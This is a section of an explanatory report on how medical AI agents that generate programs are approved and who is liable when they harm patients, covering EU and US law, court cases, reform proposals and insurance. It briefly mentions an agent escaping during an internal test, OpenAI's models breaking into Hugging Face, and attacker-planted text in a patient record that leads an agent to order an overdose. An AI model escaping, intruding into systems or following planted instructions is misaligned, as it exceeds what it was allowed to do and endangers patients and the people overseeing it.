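After the discussion paper appeared, a spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none enabled by generative AI. A few generative AI devices, including two that draft reports on chest X-rays, have "breakthrough" status, which gives the maker closer contact with the agency and priority in review but does not allow sales.

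Innolitics disagrees with the spokesperson. It cites a product from UpDoc, whose software follows up with patients between visits. The FDA cleared the product through the 510(k) procedure on December 23, 2025. Innolitics describes it as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol, with clinicians supervising. The two sides may be using different definitions, with the health department not counting a device in which conventional software makes the decisions.

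Europe has certified at least one product based on a language model. In 2025, Prof. Valmed received a certificate as a class IIb device, the second-highest of four risk levels. It answers doctors' questions from a library of vetted medical documents but does not place medical orders.

No regulator appears to have authorized a medical device that writes and runs its own programs. UpDoc is the closest precedent, but its clearance is weak evidence that the FDA would accept such a device, because a 510(k) clearance rests on equivalence to a product already on sale. UpDoc's design is a more encouraging precedent. A company that let the model interpret the doctor's request and left the dose and the order to fixed software would give reviewers something they already know how to examine, but it would lose much of the flexibility that led the hospital to want generated programs.

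## Who is liable when a generated program causes harm

A patient harmed by the hospital agent can sue for compensation, whether or not a regulator authorized the agent. But product liability, one of the main legal routes, is hard to apply to generated programs. A court has to decide whether a product was defective, often based on its condition when the maker supplied it. The company may have supplied the agent in January, while the program that ordered the overdose existed for only two seconds in June. The company can argue that the agent had no defect when it was sold, and the patient may have no faulty program to show the court.

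### Negligence, defects and responsibility for others

In a negligence case, the patient has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused the injury. Under a test of reasonable care that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, leaving out a precaution is negligent if it costs less than the probability of the harm it would prevent multiplied by the size of that harm. Suppose one order in a million is a serious overdose that a mediator would have refused, and each such overdose costs $400,000. At 10,000 orders a day, the expected loss is about $1.5 million a year. If a mediator costs $200,000 a year, a hospital that does without one is negligent by Hand's test. Courts rarely have such precise figures, but the example shows that a negligence case is mostly about what people did, such as how they tested the agent and which checks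 they installed.

Under strict product liability, a maker must pay for injuries caused by a defect in its product, however careful the maker was.

An employer has to pay for harm that its employees negligently cause in the course of their work. This rule doesn't cover software, because only a person or an organization can be an employee or a legal agent. The American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law, which US courts often follow, treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it. A hospital is therefore responsible for a nurse's careless mistake even if its managers did nothing wrong, but the same rule doesn't make it responsible for an AI agent's mistake.

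The security researcher Schneier (2026) argues in *AI and Liability* that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. A company that hired people to write summaries would be liable for their errors, so in his view excusing a company that uses AI would reward it for replacing them. His rule would treat the software like the nurse, but a court would still need a standard for judging the software's conduct, because a patient harmed by an employee normally has to show that the employee was careless.

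### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a 1985 product liability law for products that companies place on the market or put into service on or after December 9, 2026. Software explicitly counts as a product, whether it runs on the customer's computers or over the internet, and a company that provides an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. But if the agent's maker builds such software into its product, the maker is liable for harm the software's defects cause.

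The directive entitles individuals to compensation for death, injury, property damage and the loss of private data, but not for purely financial losses, such as money an agent wastes. A company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable for injuries without proof of fault, and it can't use its contract terms to limit what it owes an injured person. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the directive with JPMorgan's practice of leaving customers to bear any losses its AI agent causes.

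The directive doesn't mention programs that other software writes. It is simpler to treat the agent as the product and each program it writes as part of its behavior. If each program were a separate product that entered service when it ran, a court would have to decide who manufactured it. The directive's introductory notes, which guide courts without binding them, support treating the agent as the product. Under these notes, a manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behavior is responsible if that behavior causes harm.

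A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, any ability the product has to keep learning after sale. Expectations are especially high for devices such as life-support machines. A warning that the agent can make mistakes would not by itself make an unsafe agent safe. The company might argue that its agent makes fewer errors than doctors. That argument could help the company defend a borderline dose, but it would help much less with an order for twice a written limit, which simple software could have refused.

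A court can also find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. The EU's Court of Justice ruled this in 2015 in a case about pacemakers and implantable defibrillators, where checking each device would have meant surgery. A patient could argue that all programs from one version of the generator are a series. The argument works better if the series consists of copies of the agent, because these share a design, as pacemakers in a series do, whereas a fault in one program may be little evidence of a fault in the next.

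### Changes after the sale

Under the 1985 law, a maker could escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it supplied the product. The new directive keeps this defense but removes it for defects that come from software, updates or connected services within the maker's control. A maker has control if it can still supply updates, or if it authorizes or consents to someone else supplying them. The argument about January would therefore fail for most agents.

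If an agent couldn't perform one of its functions without a model that runs on the model developer's computers, the model is a *related service* under the directive, which treats it as a component of the agent. Suppose the developer replaces the model with one that writes worse programs, and one of those programs injures a patient. The agent's maker would be liable to the patient if it had consented to the replacement, even if it had changed nothing itself. It would also be liable for failing to provide an update needed for safety.

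If an AI system's continuous learning changes it substantially, the changed system counts as a new product from that moment. People normally have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the injury, the defect and who was responsible, and no more than ten years from when the product entered the market. The ten-year limit restarts after a substantial change, and becomes 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. By contrast, the AI Act generally requires organizations to keep logs for only six months.

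Another defense covers defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge available while the product was in the maker's control. This defense would be weak here even if nobody could have foreseen this particular program, because the defect is that the agent could carry out such an order, and it is well known that models sometimes write faulty programs. An attacker's involvement also does not reduce the company's liability if a weakness in the agent let the attacker's planted text cause the overdose.

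### When the program is missing

The patient still has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. A patient with a plausible claim can have the court order the company to disclose relevant evidence, including new documents that explain complicated records. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The company can try to disprove this and the directive's other presumptions.

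These rules leave a gap when a program has been deleted, because the duty covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal". A company that routinely deleted every program could argue that it had withheld nothing. The court must also presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm in question, and the directive's notes count a lack of legally required logging functions as such a breach. But the AI Act's logging rules won't apply to medical devices until August 2028. After that, the hospital might still delete logs too soon, even if the agent is able to keep them.

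Two other presumptions could help the patient more. One applies when a product obviously malfunctions during foreseeable use, and the notes give the example of an exploding glass bottle. The other applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient can show that a defect is likely. The notes mention machine learning as a source of such difficulty, and the patient doesn't have to explain how the AI works. If the patient has established a defect and the injury is typical of that defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the injury.

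### National laws and the withdrawn AI Liability Directive

Each EU country has to write the directive into its own law by December 9, 2026, and many were late in preparing. In late summer, the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished:

| Progress in late summer 2026 | Countries |
|---|---|
| Finished | Hungary, Croatia, Lithuania |
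| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps taken | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany has since enacted its law, which parliament passed on October 8 and the government published on October 27, according to digitalhandwerk.rocks' *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Austria had finished consulting on a draft, but as of December 4 its government had not introduced a bill in parliament. Other countries on the list may also have acted during the autumn.

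In a country that misses the deadline, a patient generally can't sue a private company under the directive itself. Judges will have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, which may be difficult if that law doesn't make clear whether software is a product.

Countries mostly can't make their rules stricter or looser than the directive's, but some differences will remain. Finland doesn't allow the defense for undiscoverable defects, while Germany does for most products. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding wording than the directive's "excessive difficulties", so patients there might obtain a presumption more easily. It is unclear whether the directive permits this wording.

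The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. It would have helped people with negligence claims by letting courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. This would have mattered most in cases against a hospital that only uses an agent, since the Product Liability Directive mainly covers makers and sellers.

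Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, wants them to cover testing and development too. Arba Kokalari, of the center-right, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. But the Act consists mainly of duties and fines, and an injured patient can't use it to claim compensation.

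Van Sparrentak has a point about testing, which *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) also identifies as part of the debate. It is doubtful whether an agent that escapes during an internal test counts as a product that its maker has put into service. The Product Liability Directive also compensates only individuals, and Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models broke into, is a company.

### Products and design defects in the United States

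Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, and courts traditionally applied it to physical goods. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled that a mushroom guide was not a product under product liability law, although two readers had become seriously ill after relying on it. The court distinguished the ideas in a book from its paper and binding, and suggested that software might be a product when it fails to work as intended.

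In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida made a similar distinction in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother claimed that a chatbot app had contributed to her 14-year-old son's suicide. The judge let her pursue product liability claims over defects in the app's design, but not over the ideas its characters expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the decision. A drug-ordering agent should be an easier case than a chatbot on this point, because its program injures people through its actions rather than through ideas it expresses.

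Once a court accepts that software is a product, it usually applies one of two tests for a defective design. Under the *consumer expectations* test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. Under the *risk-utility* test, the court compares the design's risks and benefits, and in many states the patient must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. California allows patients to use either test.

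For the hospital agent, the patient could propose a mediator as the alternative design. The patient wouldn't need the generated program to argue this, because the argument concerns the fixed parts of the agent, which still exist. The pharmacy's record of the orders and an expert who can explain the mediator would be enough to make the case.

A more unusual argument is that the program had a *manufacturing defect*, meaning it departed from the product's intended design. The maker is liable for such a defect even if it took every possible precaution. Lawyers usually treat a software bug as a design defect because every copy contains it. A generated program that exceeds the limit is more like one faulty bottle from a factory, because the company intended every program to respect the limit. No court appears to have ruled on this argument.

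### Federal approval as a defense

The maker of a medical device may also be able to rely on *preemption*, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law. A 1976 statute prevents states from adding to, or departing from, federal device safety requirements. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court applied the statute to lawsuits over devices with premarket approval. The FDA had examined the device's safety in detail, so a jury could not in effect require a different design. A patient can still sue if the maker broke a federal requirement and state law imposes a matching duty.

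Preemption usually doesn't protect the makers of devices that the FDA has cleared through the 510(k) procedure. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court reasoned that this procedure compares a device with an existing one instead of setting safety requirements for it. The law is less settled for devices with De Novo classification. Most AI-enabled devices have 510(k) clearance, so their makers usually can't count on this defense.

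No court appears to have decided whether preemption covers changes under a predetermined change control plan. A maker with premarket approval could argue that the FDA approved the plan, including its tests, so a jury that demanded a different test would be adding to the FDA's requirements. The patient could reply that *Riegel* depended on the FDA's review of the device itself, and that the FDA never saw the new version. The maker's argument is probably stronger for a narrow change, such as support for a listed camera, than for a replacement model that writes different programs. It would be weakest if the maker had departed from the plan, because the patient could then show that the maker had broken a federal requirement.

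Suppose the FDA had approved the hospital agent to write one-off programs on condition that it never ordered more than 600 mg a day. A patient who received 1,200 mg could claim that the agent had violated that condition. A frail patient harmed by 600 mg would have a harder case, because arguing that the limit was too high would mean challenging the FDA's approval.

### Court cases about AI

Few court cases have involved agents that act, and none of the following concerns an injury from a generated program:

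| Case | Type of AI | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Canada, 2024) | Chatbot | The airline had to compensate a passenger for wrong advice about a discount |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (US, 2025) | Chatbot | The judge let design-defect claims proceed, and the parties later agreed to settle |
| Google case (Germany, June 2026) | Search summaries | The court held Google liable for its summaries |
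| *MacIsaac v. Google* (Canada) | Search summary | A musician sued after a summary falsely called him a sex offender; the case was still pending in June 2026 |
| *Mobley v. Workday* (US) | Software that screens job applicants | A judge accepted in 2024 that the vendor could be liable as its customers' agent, and in 2025 let the age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of a group |
| *Amazon v. Perplexity* (US, filed November 2025) | Shopping agent | Amazon objected to the agent's access to its store; the case is not about an injury |

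In the Air Canada case, the tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Schneier sees the decision as a potential precedent for holding companies to a duty of care for their chatbots, but it came from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts. The German court also rejected Google's defense that users could check the summaries themselves.

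Since January 2026, a California statute has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from using the defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute that the AI caused the harm, or argue that someone else was also at fault.

### An overdose without the program

Suppose a doctor asks the hospital agent for "several smaller doses over the rest of the evening". The agent places eight orders of 150 mg each, for a total of 1,200 mg, which is twice the limit. Nurses give every dose, and the patient suffers lasting liver damage. The agent, which the hospital had bought from a software company, had no mediator. The harness deleted the program, the prompt and the tool results when the run ended, but the pharmacy kept the eight orders.

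Those orders together exceed 600 mg, so they would have broken Rule 1 even if the patient had taken none of the drug that day. A wrong total from the ordering system therefore can't explain them, although it could have explained the 650 mg in the split-dose example. The missing records leave other questions open, such as whether the model misread the request, the prompt was badly written, or an attacker had planted text in the patient's record.

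The patient's best claim in the EU is against the company that sold the agent. An agent with a 600 mg limit that orders 1,200 mg has arguably obviously malfunctioned, so the court could presume that it was defective. The court could then presume that the defect caused the patient's liver damage, since such damage is typical of an overdose of many painkillers. The company might try to show that the doctor explicitly asked for eight doses, but an agent that was supposed to enforce the limit should have refused.

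In the United States, the patient could argue that the company should have included a mediator. Many states also let a jury infer a defect from an accident that would not ordinarily happen without one, if the evidence makes other causes unlikely. The company might rely on the *learned intermediary* rule, under which a device maker can warn the doctor instead of the patient. *Beyond the Algorithm* (Grimm and McCormack, 2026) describes this rule as leaving clinicians exposed to liability while protecting makers. But the rule mainly concerns warnings, so it would help much less against a claim about the missing mediator. Premarket approval could be a stronger defense.

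To hold the model developer liable in the EU, the patient would have to show that the model was a defective component and had made the agent defective. The developer could respond that the agent's design was at fault because it let a general-purpose model order drugs without checks. US law also generally requires proof that the component was defective, or that its supplier took a substantial part in building it into the final product. Both claims are hard to prove without the prompt, because the model may have correctly followed bad instructions.

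EU law lets the patient recover the full amount from either company if both are liable. The patient would probably choose the software company, which could then try to recover part of the money from the model developer. The software company would then need the deleted prompt and program.

In 2001, the EU's Court of Justice applied the product liability rules to a hospital that had made its own fluid for preserving a donated kidney. In 2011, it ruled that a hospital was not liable as a producer merely because it had used a defective heated mattress that burned a patient. A hospital that built its own agent would therefore be in a different position from one that bought it. The new directive also treats a hospital as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product without the maker's consent and then puts it into service, and removing a dose check could be such a modification.

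Otherwise, the patient would have to prove negligence under national law. US courts also usually treat hospitals as providers of a service, not sellers of the products they use. The patient could argue that a careful hospital would not have let an agent place orders without a mediator or a doctor's confirmation. The hospital would also be responsible for any negligence by the nurses it employed, who gave 1,200 mg without questioning the dose.

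To hold the doctor liable, the patient would have to prove that a competent doctor would have acted differently and that this would have prevented the injury. An expert might testify that the request was too vague, or that the doctor should have checked the orders. The doctor could reply that the hospital had set up the agent to work without such a check. Grimm and McCormack cite research finding that clinicians can be liable for malpractice even if they relied on AI in good faith. Still, the doctor seems less to blame than whoever decided to let the agent work alone.

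Deleting the program would not automatically count against anyone in a US federal court. Judges can penalize a party for losing electronic evidence that it had a duty to keep because it expected a lawsuit. They can tell a jury to assume the evidence was unfavorable only if the party meant to keep it from the other side. Routine deletion two seconds after a run wouldn't show that intent. If the hospital kept deleting related records after it learned of the injury, it could be at much greater risk of a penalty.

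### Proposals for reform

Some scholars want developers to pay for harm even if no one can prove a defect. Gabriel Weil argued in 2024 for compulsory insurance, strict liability for especially dangerous AI development, and punitive damages for conduct that risks disasters too large for any company to compensate. His main concern is catastrophe, so his proposal is poorly suited to harms such as an overdose from a drug-ordering agent. A model developer also has little control over whether a hospital installs a mediator, so making the developer pay for every injury could discourage useful products without improving the checks on them.

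Ryan Abbott proposed nearly the opposite in *The Reasonable Computer* (2018). Once a maker shows that its software is safer than a person doing the same job, courts would apply negligence instead of strict liability and judge the software's act as they would a person's. A court wouldn't need the generated program to do this, because an expert can compare the order with what a competent doctor would have ordered. However, patients would not be compensated for mistakes that a reasonable person might also have made. It may also be hard to show that an agent is safer overall if it makes fewer mistakes than people but worse ones.

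The approach to liability in Bryan Choi's *Crashworthy Code* (2019) may suit generated programs best. Carmakers can't prevent every crash, but courts expect them to design cars that protect people when one happens. Choi argues that courts should treat software similarly, since nobody can remove every bug. In the hospital agent's case, a court would consider whether the company had limited the damage a faulty program could do, for instance with a mediator. However, courts can draw on decades of crash tests for cars and have no comparable tests for agents. Even good dose limits also can't prevent injuries from doses within them.

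Another option is a compensation fund that pays patients without a finding of fault. The United States has one for vaccine injuries, which it finances with a tax on each dose. With the earlier figures of one serious overdose per million orders and $400,000 per overdose, a fund for drug-ordering agents would need 40 cents per order before administrative costs. A flat charge would give companies no reason to make their agents safer, so the fund would have to charge careful companies less. The fund would still need records to establish whether an agent had caused the injury.

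In 2017 the European Parliament suggested considering a legal status for advanced robots that would make them responsible for the damage they caused. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter the following year. An agent has no money unless someone gives it some, so a maker could use this legal status to limit its own liability.

### What insurers cover and exclude

Insurance often determines whether a patient who wins actually gets paid. Several kinds of policy could apply to the overdose, but each has gaps:

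| Policy | What it usually covers | Possible gap |
|---|---|---|
| Medical malpractice | Negligent care by doctors and hospitals | The insurer may dispute whether an unsupervised agent's order was medical care |
| General liability | Injuries to other people and damage to their property | Many policies exclude professional services, and some now exclude generative AI |
| Technology errors and omissions | Customers' financial losses from faulty software | Many policies exclude bodily injury |
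| Cyber | Costs of hacking and lost data | Many policies exclude bodily injury |

The software company could therefore have two policies but no cover for this patient's injury, because one excludes injuries and the other excludes generative AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Older policies often don't mention AI, leaving insurers and customers to argue afterwards about what the policies cover.

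The new EU rules may create further gaps in insurance coverage. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), an article for German insurance brokers, urges them to check business customers' policies before the law changes. Reed Smith gives companies similar advice and lists software, lost data and psychological injury among the risks to check.

Some insurers now sell cover for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the insurance company Armilla began offering a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that can pay claims when an AI system performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. Under such a policy, a company whose agent had always made one serious mistake in a million orders might not be covered for that mistake, because the agent's performance had not worsened. AIUC ties its insurance to certification under the AIUC-1 standard.

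Insurers' main difficulty is that many customers may depend on the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 500 hospitals, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss each year. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects to pay $5 million a year and will pay more than $12 million only about once in 500 years. If all the losses come from one faulty model update, the average is still $5 million, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $500 million in the other. It would have to hold far larger reserves, charge more, or limit how many users of the same model it covers.
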